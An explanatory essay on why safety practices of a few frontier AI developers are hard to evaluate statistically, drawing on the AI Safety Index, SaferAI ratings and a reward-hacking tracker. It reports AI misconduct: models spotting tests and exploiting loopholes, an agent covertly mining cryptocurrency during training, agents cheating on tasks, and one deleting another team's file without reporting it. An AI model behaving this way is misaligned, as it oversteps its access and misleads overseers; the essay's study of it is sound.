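# Learning which safety practices work from a handful of frontier AI developers

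## Why a handful of companies is hard to learn from

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. A safety practice is anything a developer does to reduce the harm its models might cause, such as paying outside experts to test a model before release, training it to refuse certain requests, or watching for misuse after release. Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

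Governments, insurers and the companies themselves want to know which of these practices reduce harm. In medicine or education, researchers usually answer such questions by comparing many people who received a treatment with many who did not. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a similar comparison would have few companies in each group.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whether other companies also count as frontier developers depends on how far behind the leaders they are allowed to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a generous cutoff, including systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. If one company's best model trails the leaders by three months and another's by six,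 a one-year cutoff easily includes both, while a four-month cutoff excludes the second.

Other counts are based on what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. The AI Safety Index, a published scorecard, grades nine companies.

The choice matters for research because including more companies means comparing companies that are less alike. A developer ten months behind the leaders works with weaker models and can copy what the leaders have already learned about making such models safe. If it has fewer incidents than they do, its practices may have little to do with the difference.

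### What it means for a practice to work

Suppose a company has outsiders test a model before release, and over the next year criminals use the model in ten serious frauds. The causal effect of the testing is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the practice, here ten frauds, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same company had released the same model in the same year without the testing. If Y(0) is fourteen, the testing prevented four frauds.

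But nobody sees the fourteen, because it belongs to a year that did not happen. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name from Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). The section *Problem of causal inference* in Stef van Buuren's statistics textbook gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new operation, Joyce would have died after one, but the doctors cannot know that. At least half of the information needed to work out a treatment's effect on any one patient is always missing.

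The standard workaround is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. If researchers randomly assign a treatment to a large number of units (a unit is whatever a study compares, such as a patient, a company or a conversation), the treated and untreated groups will be much alike in every other respect, so the untreated group's outcomes can stand in for the missing Y(0). This is why Holland (1985), an earlier version of the same paper, says that correlation does not imply causation and yet conclusions from a carefully designed experiment are often valid.

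Nobody hands out safety practices to AI companies by lot. Companies choose them, and they choose for reasons. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization*, a review of research on decisions in organisations, describes the trouble in general terms: when firms select themselves into a treatment, a comparison between those that did and those that did not can mislead. The usual culprit is a confounder, something that affects both who adopts a practice and how things turn out. Take a company with an unusually capable model. Its managers worry more, so they commission more outside testing. Criminals also get more use out of the model, so it figures in more incidents. Anyone who lined up testing against incidents across the industry would conclude that testing does harm. (A confounder can just as easily flatter a practice, as when a careful company both tests more and makes fewer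 mistakes for other reasons.)

Comparisons between companies also suffer from interference, where one company's practice changes another's outcomes. Suppose one developer starts blocking requests for help with malware, and the people who wanted that help move to a rival. Incidents fall at the first company and rise at the second. The gap between them then overstates what the blocking achieved, because part of the harm only moved. If the rival copies the blocking instead, the gap shrinks towards zero even though the practice works. Some interference is almost certain in an industry where a few companies watch each other closely and compete for the same users.

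In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control assign a treatment in a way unrelated to the outcome, or nearly so. For example, a server fault at an AI company might cause a third of all conversations to bypass a safety filter for one afternoon, regardless of the user or topic. The company would learn what the filter does by comparing the filtered conversations with the unfiltered ones.

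### How little a small sample can show

Even without confounders or interference, the small number of companies strictly limits what a comparison can show. Researchers usually judge a difference by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the practice made no difference. By convention, they take a p-value of 5 percent or less as a sign that luck alone is a poor explanation.

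With only a handful of companies, anyone can work out the p-value by counting. Suppose three developers use outside testing, three do not, and all three that use it have fewer incidents than any of the others. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, and only one of them picks the three safest, so luck would produce this result one time in 20. This is the strongest possible result, and it only just reaches the 5 percent mark. With three companies, one of which uses the practice, the best possible p-value is one in three. Twelve companies split evenly could reach one in 924, but if eleven of the twelve use the practice, the best possible p-value is one in 12, so comparing companies can no longer show whether a practice helps once nearly all of them have adopted it.

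A small p-value counts only against luck. A confounder will produce one just as readily as a real effect.

A study can also make the opposite mistake and miss an effect that exists. The chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size is called its statistical power. Suppose six of twelve companies have a practice that halves the yearly chance of a serious incident, from 40 percent to 20 percent. After one year, a standard test (Fisher's exact test, looking only for an improvement, at the 5 percent level) would detect that large effect only about 6 times in 100. To reach the 80 percent power that researchers commonly aim for, the study would need more than 60 companies in each group. A comparison of a handful of AI developers that finds no difference is therefore very little evidence that a practice doesn't work.

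Rare outcomes reduce statistical power further, even when there are many units to study. If the odds of an air accident rose from one in three million flights to one in two million, dozens of accidents would have to happen before anyone could be confident that the odds had changed.

### Four levels of data

Although there are few companies, they produce a great deal. A developer releases several models a year. Each model involves many training runs, and in each run a model learns from data under a particular set of instructions and rewards. Users then have an enormous number of conversations with the finished models.

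Safety practices get harder to test by experiment as their scope widens from a single conversation to a training run, a model or a whole company. A company can switch a filter on for a random half of its conversations and have an answer within days. It can carry out two small training runs that differ in a single step. Outsiders can put the same dangerous questions to dozens of released models. But many of the practices that people argue about apply to the whole company, such as whether the board can halt a release or whether outside testers see every new model first. Such a rule covers every model, run and conversation at once, so it varies only between companies or within one company over time.

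A million conversations with one company's models measure very precisely how often those models do harm, but they all come from one company with one set of rules. Counting each conversation as a separate trial of those rules would give a tiny p-value without showing how the company would have done under different rules. Comparing the company with its own past avoids some of this problem, since its staff and habits stay roughly the same. But from one year to the next the models become more capable and attackers more experienced, and either change may affect the outcome more than the new rule does.

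Data are more plentiful on parts of a company's work, such as a single filter, than on the company as a whole, but judging the company from those parts is what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. On that view, an experiment on a filter gives good evidence about the filter but weak evidence about whether the company that built it would hold back a dangerous model.

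### Practices and outcomes

Researchers can measure practices, such as publishing a safety framework or hiring outside testers, or outcomes, such as money lost to fraud, stolen data and injuries. Practices are much easier to observe, which is why much of the evidence is about them. Bengio and colleagues could count exactly how many companies had safety frameworks. For AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate imagery, they found many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. A researcher who counts frameworks and concludes that the companies with more of them are safer is assuming that frameworks improve safety, which is what the study should test.

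Safety test results record what a model does, but they are only an indirect measure of harm in the world, and they are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Outsiders also see only a selection of the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings, and developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential material.

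Incident counts can mislead. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential, voluntary reports, mostly from pilots, about events that seemed dangerous. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that because reporting is voluntary, a change in the number of reports doesn't reliably indicate a change in safety. Similarly, an AI company that improves its monitoring will probably find more incidents, so it may look less safe even if its safety has improved.

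### Learning from a single event

In management research, *Experiencing the Improbable* (Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira, 2009) distinguishes two views of rare events. They can be used to estimate a frequency, which has the problems described above, or each can be treated as a singular event to make sense of.

The classic statement of the second approach is by March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*. They asked how organisations learn from only a few events, when history is "not generous with experience", and described two broad strategies. One is to experience an event more richly, by attending to more of its details and interpreting it in more than one way. The other is to simulate experience the organisation did not have, by studying events that nearly happened and working through histories that might have happened. The "or fewer" in the title refers to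 simulation, since an organisation can try to learn from an accident it has never had.

The Flight Safety Foundation (2022), an aviation safety body, restates the first strategy as treating an accident as a detailed story rather than a single data point. People with different expertise interpret the story differently, and the organisation learns by combining their interpretations. An AI incident that counts as one entry in a database may involve hundreds of decisions by engineers, managers and the AI system itself. A researcher can ask whether a particular safety practice affected each decision. Process tracing does this more systematically, by testing rival explanations of one case against detailed evidence about the steps that led to the outcome.

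Tamuz defines a near accident as an event that did no damage but could have done under slightly different circumstances. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* notes that such events happen often enough for statistical analysis, while accidents are too rare. Near accidents can also reveal a danger in time to act on it. Tamuz describes how analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, although they were following at the prescribed distance. The reports had revealed the danger, but the warning never reached the right officials at the aviation regulator, which took no corrective action until several accidents had occurred.

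People can take a near miss either as proof of success or as evidence of a weakness in the system, according to *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), a Claims Journal report on research into airlines. If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and a monitor stops it, the developer can say that the monitor works, while a critic can say that the agent tried to get out. Both are right, and the event alone doesn't show how much either should worry about the next one.

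Imagining alternatives is a way to estimate the missing Y(0) by reasoning. The same article describes an accident involving a Boeing 737 on a relatively short runway, where the airline's approach had worked before. Investigators concluded that the accident probably would not have happened on a longer runway with everything else the same. This causal claim is believable even though it rests on a single case, because engineers understand very well how an aircraft slows down. Nobody understands a company's decisions that well, so an investigator who wants to say what an AI developer would have done without its safety framework has to guess how particular people would have behaved under pressure from competitors. That guess is only as good as the records of what they knew and discussed.

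March and colleagues warned in the abstract of *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* that the methods they observed do not guarantee agreement on what happened, valid knowledge, better performance or even the organisation's survival. That warning involves two standards, which Rerup and Zbaracki define in *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* (2021). Validity is the extent to which a lesson helps people understand, predict and control events, and reliability is the extent to which the lesson is public, stable and shared. A lesson can meet either standard without the other, as when an industry agrees on a false one. Rerup and Zbaracki studied what four different parties learned from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994. Some of the new knowledge met both standards, but more often it met each only in part, and politics influenced which lessons people accepted.

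Starbuck's *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009) gives a psychological reason to expect this: rare events create uncertainty, and people respond with wishful thinking and a retreat to what they already believed. The evidence may also be poor. Tamuz notes that in a single complicated accident it can be hard to tell a precursor from a coincidence, and that disputes over liability can obscure the causes. When organisations use the same data for both discipline and learning, people disclose less. An AI developer that expects a lawsuit after an incident has a similar reason to withhold its logs, which outside researchers would need most.

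## Grading nine companies: the AI Safety Index

One way to find out which safety practices work is to rank companies by their practices and by how much harm their models cause, then see whether the two rankings agree. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both. The index, now in its fourth edition, is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies.

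### How the index is made

The index has 37 indicators in six domains. Ten concern information sharing, nine current harms and six risk assessment, such as whether outsiders test a model before release. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety have four each. (Existential safety means a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.)

For each indicator, the Future of Life Institute compiled a sheet of evidence on every company, mostly from public sources. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey about matters that rarely become public, such as their internal whistleblowing rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

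Seven outside experts graded the evidence, which ran up to June 3, 2026. Each reviewer covered only the domains they knew well and gave every company one letter grade per domain, guided by a short description of what each letter should mean. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. Their grades were averaged to give a score for each domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. The four indicators on existential safety therefore count together for as much as the ten on information sharing.

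The index uses the American grading scale, in which an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms grade | In points | Published framework | Returned survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.7 | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.0 | yes | yes |
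| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 1.7 | no | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 1.7 | no | no |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.7 | no | no |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0 | no | no |

The Future of Life Institute grades companies to make their conduct visible and comparable, and to follow it over time. Some of the most useful findings for this purpose are simple counts. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, and almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. The index also records that four of the leading companies weakened their pledges to pause development, which Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). None of these findings needs a statistical test. Using the grades to argue that a practice works is a problem, though,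 and the Institute doesn't claim that they measure the effect of any practice.

### Testing whether safety frameworks reduce harm

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework. If frameworks reduce harm, those five should have better grades for current harms. Their grades average 1.48 points, compared with 1.03 for the other four, a gap of a little under half a letter grade.

A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a gap at least this large. It keeps the nine grades fixed and assigns the label "has a framework" to each of the 126 possible sets of five companies. The nine grades total 11.5 points, of which the four companies without a framework have 4.1, so a reshuffled gap is at least as large as the real one whenever the four unlabelled companies total 4.1 points or fewer. This happens in 31 of the 126 groupings, 17 in which the unlabelled four include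 both companies that got an F and 14 in which they include one. The p-value is therefore about 0.25, so luck alone could easily have produced the gap.

The overall scores favor companies with frameworks by construction, because they include a domain that grades the frameworks themselves. The result on these scores looks much stronger, with only 3 of the 126 groupings matching or beating the real one (p = 0.02).

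A useful check is to run the same test on something that can't plausibly prevent harm, such as returning the survey. The five companies that returned it average 1.82 points for current harms and the other four 0.60. Only 5 of 126 groupings do as well, so the p-value is 0.04. On the overall score, the five that answered are exactly the top five, which is the most extreme result that nine companies can give. Anyone who trusted these tests would have to conclude that filling in a questionnaire protects the public better than a safety framework does. It is far more likely that companies which answer surveys have more safety staff and more to show, and that their answers give reviewers something to credit. xAI, which had always returned the survey since the first edition, didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. (It also had a very bad year for other reasons.)

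The companies' home countries confound the framework comparison, and this confounder is just as hard to remove. All five companies with a framework are American or, like Google DeepMind, American-owned, and the four without one are Chinese or French. Any difference between the two groups could come from the countries' laws, markets or languages rather than the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators differently.

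A yes-or-no label also ignores the difference between Anthropic's detailed framework and xAI's thin one. The index grades the quality of the frameworks as well. Across the nine companies, those grades and the grades for current harms have a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Chance alone would give a correlation that strong, in either direction, only about 4 percent of the time. This is the best evidence in the index that frameworks help. Its main weakness is how the two sets of grades came about, rather than the possibility of luck.

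### What the grade for current harms measures

Of the nine indicators of current harms, only one is a record of serious incidents, and it also covers how well the company responded. Four are collections of benchmarks, which are standard test questions for AI models. Three are about the company's practices: whether it stops users from training the safeguards out of its models, whether it watermarks AI-made text and images, and how it treats private data. The last is about military use. A company can therefore improve its grade for harms by adopting more practices, so the correlation is partly between some practices and others.

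One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Future of Life Institute agrees. It lists psychosis, harm to education and concentration of power among the things benchmarks miss, and says the domain probably understates the scope of harm.

Frameworks also mostly address catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than current harms. xAI got its F after its Grok model produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including some 23,000 of children, according to researchers cited in the index. Even an excellent plan for preventing biological attacks would not have stopped this. And if a framework did prevent such an attack, the grade for current harms would be the same as if nobody had attempted one.

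Reviewers could see which company they were grading. In drug trials, the people who judge patients' health often aren't told who received the drug, because knowing could bias them. A reviewer who admires a company's safety framework may judge its incident record more leniently. Reviewers may also judge a company that talks about safety more harshly because they expect more of it. They explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although the index also lists military work by OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether those who liked a company's framework were also lenient about its harms.

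Disclosure also affects the grades. Ten of the 37 indicators are about openness or public positions, including one for returning the survey and one for endorsing a statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute admits that companies control what they reveal, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Openness about incidents can help or hurt a company's grade. During a training run at Alibaba, an AI agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Alibaba's firewall caught it, and the researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers credited the company for dealing with the problem properly, but a company that had kept quiet about the same event would have no incident on its record.

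Meta's grade has a simpler weakness. Its model had no results on any of the four benchmark collections, which separated the other companies most clearly, so reviewers had to grade Meta on the remaining evidence.

The index is also designed to compare a company with its own past. Thirty-five of the 37 indicators carried over from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded eight companies. But the two new ones, incidents and military use, are both in the current harms domain. If a company's grade in that domain fell between the two editions, its conduct may have got worse, or the new indicators may have revealed problems that already existed.

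### The most that nine companies could show

Better measurement would still leave only nine companies. If they split five to four, the smallest possible p-value is one in 126. It rises to one in 36 for a seven-to-two split and one in nine for an eight-to-one split.

Many practices in the index split the companies unevenly. Whistleblowing policies, for example, separate Anthropic and OpenAI from the other seven. Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, none has better grades for current harms than these two, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind do equally well, so the p-value is 2/36, or 5.6 percent. Without that tie, it would be 2.8 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

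Another difficulty is that, with 37 indicators in the index, people could look through all of them and report only those that show a difference. For example, if Meta is left out, four companies have frameworks and four don't, and the companies with frameworks have the better average in all four benchmark collections. Comparing this split with all 70 ways to divide eight companies into two groups of four gives p-values of 0.10 for HELM Safety and 0.40 for AIR-Bench (both run by Stanford), 0.27 for TrustLLM, and 0.04 for the dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A researcher who reported only the dashboard result would appear to have found a statistically significant difference.

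Even with a single benchmark, the result can depend on which scores are averaged. HELM Safety consists of five tests, and Google's Gemini scored zero on the one for social bias. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores, so it apparently excludes the zero. Excluding it was probably sensible, because random guessing on a multiple-choice test would get some answers right, and a zero suggests that the scoring software couldn't read Gemini's answers. But including the zero raises the p-value from 0.10 to 0.24.

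The usual protection against chance findings is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 37 indicators, the threshold becomes 0.00135, or about one in 740. With nine companies, even a perfect result has at least a one in 126 probability of occurring by chance, however the companies divide, so no indicator could pass. With twelve companies split evenly, an indicator could narrowly pass, but only with a perfect result. The correction is strict, especially when indicators overlap as much as these do, and a researcher who names a single practice and a single outcome in advance doesn't need it. For the index, a researcher would now have to name them before the next edition, since the grades in this one are already public.

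Statistical power is low too. Within the two groups, the grades for current harms have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about one point. If five companies have a practice and four lack it, the practice's effect would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations for a two-sided t-test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A safety framework would have to lift a company from a D to better than a B. The gap between companies with and without frameworks is only about half a standard deviation, and the test would detect an effect of that size about one time in ten. So the p-value of 0.25 isn't evidence against frameworks either.

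Counting serious incidents instead of comparing grades would measure harm more directly, but it would take several disasters to show anything. Suppose the companies with a practice and those without have equal exposure, meaning that the same number of people use their models in the same ways. If the practice does nothing, each incident is equally likely to happen in either group. The chance that four incidents would all happen at companies without the practice is then one in 16, slightly above the usual 5 percent threshold. For five incidents, it is one in 32, or 3 percent. If a sixth then happens at a company with the practice, the p-value goes back up to 11 percent. Waiting for five incidents may be tolerable for lesser harms, but it would be much too late for attacks with biological weapons.

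Exposure is far from equal in practice. The index lists five cases of violence, overdose or suicide with an alleged or reported link to OpenAI's ChatGPT. For Mistral, it lists only a theft of source code by hackers. This doesn't show that Mistral is safer, because far more people use ChatGPT. If the companies with a given safety practice had 80 percent of all use, five incidents would all happen at those companies by chance about a third of the time, but two incidents would both happen at the other companies only one time in 25. Incident counts can't show whether a practice works without data on how much people use each company's models, and for what.

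### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

The non-profit research organisation SaferAI has examined a single practice in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Each score runs from 0 percent, if the framework doesn't mention the matter, to 100 percent, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider". At least two other researchers checked every score. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree, which the index's confidential grades don't allow.

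The scores are low. Anthropic got 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and the Canadian company Cohere 8, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing the gap between the median and that level could make AI substantially safer, but they acknowledge that this assumes better frameworks reduce risk. Their data can't test that assumption because they include no measure of harm and no company without a framework to compare with the 12 that have one.

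SaferAI and the index rank the frameworks of the five companies they both cover in almost the same order. The only difference is that SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework leaves more to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute had its own reviewers do the grading, but it took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the index probably missed anything important that SaferAI overlooked.

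A high score also doesn't prove good practice, as Stelling and colleagues point out. A company can earn points for defining a dangerous-capability threshold that is too high to catch anything. It can also ignore its promises. xAI committed to sharing its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies normally publish them. Conversely, a careful company that writes little down would score badly. The ratings also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that SaferAI had scored.

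SaferAI's scores could still be useful in a study of outcomes. They measure, on a fixed scale, how much of a practice each company has committed to, and the raters read policy documents instead of incident records. A researcher who found good data on harm elsewhere could compare it with the scores without worrying that the same panel had graded both.

### When the sample is the whole industry

Some readers will object that these tests are unnecessary. Pollsters need statistics because they question a thousand people to learn about millions. The nine companies in the index, these readers would say, are nearly the whole frontier industry, so the gap between those with frameworks and those without has no sampling error.

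This is right as a description of the grades. The companies with frameworks do have better grades for current harms on average, whatever the p-value. But the claim that frameworks reduce harm also depends on the grade each company would have got if it had made the opposite choice about its framework, and nobody has seen those grades. A permutation test fills them in by assuming that frameworks make no difference, so that each company would have had the same grade either way. The test then measures how often choosing five of the nine companies at random would produce a gap this large.

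The figure of 0.25 is therefore correct only if frameworks were assigned to companies at random. The companies chose for themselves, so the true uncertainty about what frameworks do is larger.

The nine companies are also not quite the whole population of frontier AI developers. The Future of Life Institute chose them partly from a public leaderboard on April 11, 2026. It kept DeepSeek, which had no model in the top ten at the time, and it requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI's list of 12 leaves out four of the nine and adds seven others, including Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frameworks. Adding those two to the index would change the gap. Most people who want to know whether frameworks work are also thinking about the future. A government deciding whether to make frameworks compulsory cares about next year's companies and models, and for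 that purpose even a complete record of this year's is only a sample.

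## Testing many models from the same few companies

Nine companies are too few for most statistical comparisons, but they have released far more than nine models, so an obvious remedy is to treat each model, rather than each company, as a data point. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, provides the data to try this. The AI security company Gray Swan launched it on December 1, 2026, with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run them on new models and publish every result.

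### How often AI agents cheat

One of the tracker's 17 tests measures reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored or checked instead of doing the task properly. NIST, the American standards agency, links the problem to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and so can also reward it for finding a loophole. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described examples in models from several developers. When asked, the models disavowed cheating, so they apparently understood what users wanted.

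Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which each model cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The results vary widely, as the rates for nine of the models show.

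| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

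The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. The two highest belong to Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are closed models, although Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, writes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fared worst. Open-weight models did do badly as a group, with rates from 16.6 to 44.1 percent.

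A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), names seven developers behind the tested models: the four in the table, Nvidia, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. The AI Safety Index grades nine developers. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

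### Why 54 models can be worth only 12

Models from the same company are not independent. Much the same staff train them, on overlapping data and with similar methods, and the company uses the same policies to decide when each model is ready for release. How one model behaves is therefore a fair guide to how the next will behave, so the next one adds less information than a model from a new company would.

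Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, two models from one company are no more alike than two from different companies. If it is 1, all of a company's models get the same score. For N models, with m from each company, the number of independent models that would give the same amount of information is:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If N scores are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/N. But each model's score has covariance ρσ² with the score of each of the m − 1 other models from the same company. These covariances multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing the sample size by that number.

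The tracker's tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each cover 54 models. Suppose those were six models from each of nine companies, with ρ = 0.7. The denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5, so the 54 models would carry as much information as 12 independent ones. Testing 60 models from each company, or 540 in total, would raise the effective sample size only to 12.8. Its upper limit is the number of companies divided by ρ, which here is about 12.9.

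The gain in statistical power is just as modest. With nine companies split five to four, testing six models per company instead of one would lower the smallest effect a study is likely to detect from about 2.2 standard deviations to about 1.9.

ρ depends on the test and can be higher than 0.7. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models from nine developers on questions from 19 public safety benchmarks. Anthropic's two models averaged 88 and 90 points out of 100, OpenAI's three scored between 83 and 86, and Mistral's two scored 45 and 48. Across all nine developers, the correlation within a company is about 0.94. With an average of two models per company, the 18 models provide about as much information as nine independent models, so testing a second model from the same company added almost no information.

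For reward hacking, by contrast, Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, nearly the full spread of the test, so ρ must be much lower and the 20 models provide more independent information. However, a policy that covers all of Google's models equally can't explain why one cheats nearly eight times as often as another, so the cause must be something that differs between them.

### What more models can answer

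More testing is a very good way to learn how a particular model behaves. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and more scenarios would narrow it. Experimenters can also change one feature of a task and see how the model responds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, some of which could see a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. Since only the label differed, this is strong evidence that rejecting a cheat offers little protection once other agents have seen it. But the agents ran on only six models, so the result is much less certain for other models.

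The tracker can also show how a company's models change from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. Customers can use that information even if nobody outside Anthropic knows why the rate fell.

Tests of many models also show how much companies differ. For example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four developers' models.

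A second source can show whether such differences depend on who does the testing. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which covers 56 models, on the same day as the tracker. The index combines five sets of test questions into a score for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless questions, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Refusing a dangerous request and doing a job honestly are different behaviours, so the index can't confirm or refute the cheating rates. Gray Swan also supported the work on the list of risks published with the index, so the two sources are not completely separate.

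The index also tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis reaches closed models through their makers' services, but runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. This is a sensible way to imitate what a criminal could do with each model. For judging safety practices, though, it compares one company's model plus its filters with another company's model alone.

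### Which practice made the difference

Suppose a researcher wants to know why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the only two companies in the AI Safety Index with published whistleblowing policies. Those policies belong to companies, so a permutation test of whether they matter has to reshuffle companies, not models. There are 21 ways to pick two companies out of seven, so the smallest possible p-value is one in 21. Treating every model as independent would make the evidence look overwhelming, because if ten of the 20 models came from these two companies, luck would give them the seven lowest cheating rates only one time in 646.

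That figure accounts only for chance. OpenAI and Anthropic also score nearly twice the median in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, and they differ from their rivals in staff, data and training methods. Any of these differences could explain the low rates. Testing a hundred more models from the same seven companies would measure the gap more precisely but would not help show which difference is responsible. To isolate one cause, a developer would have to keep the others constant, which is possible when comparing models within one training programme.

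Testing more models does help when a company applies a practice to only some of its models, such as publishing their weights. In the data from Emmerson and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model scored 83.5, compared with 83.7 and 85.6 for its two closed ones. Google's open-weight model scored 72.4 and its closed one 73.7. The gaps within each company were much smaller than the gap between the companies. This is weak evidence, from only two companies, that open-weight models do badly in some rankings mainly because of who makes them. The scores don't measure what people can do with a model after they download and alter it.

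### Capability and release date

A more capable model may notice loopholes that a weaker one misses, but it can also complete more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, which suggests that their training suppressed cheating only on tasks they could solve honestly. A low rate in the tracker could therefore mean that a company trained its model well, or that the 25 scenarios were easy for the model.

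The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the test. Simple changes that closed loopholes in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cut the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88 percent, in the same models. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Researchers shouldn't compare one company's rate on an easy test with another's on a hard one.

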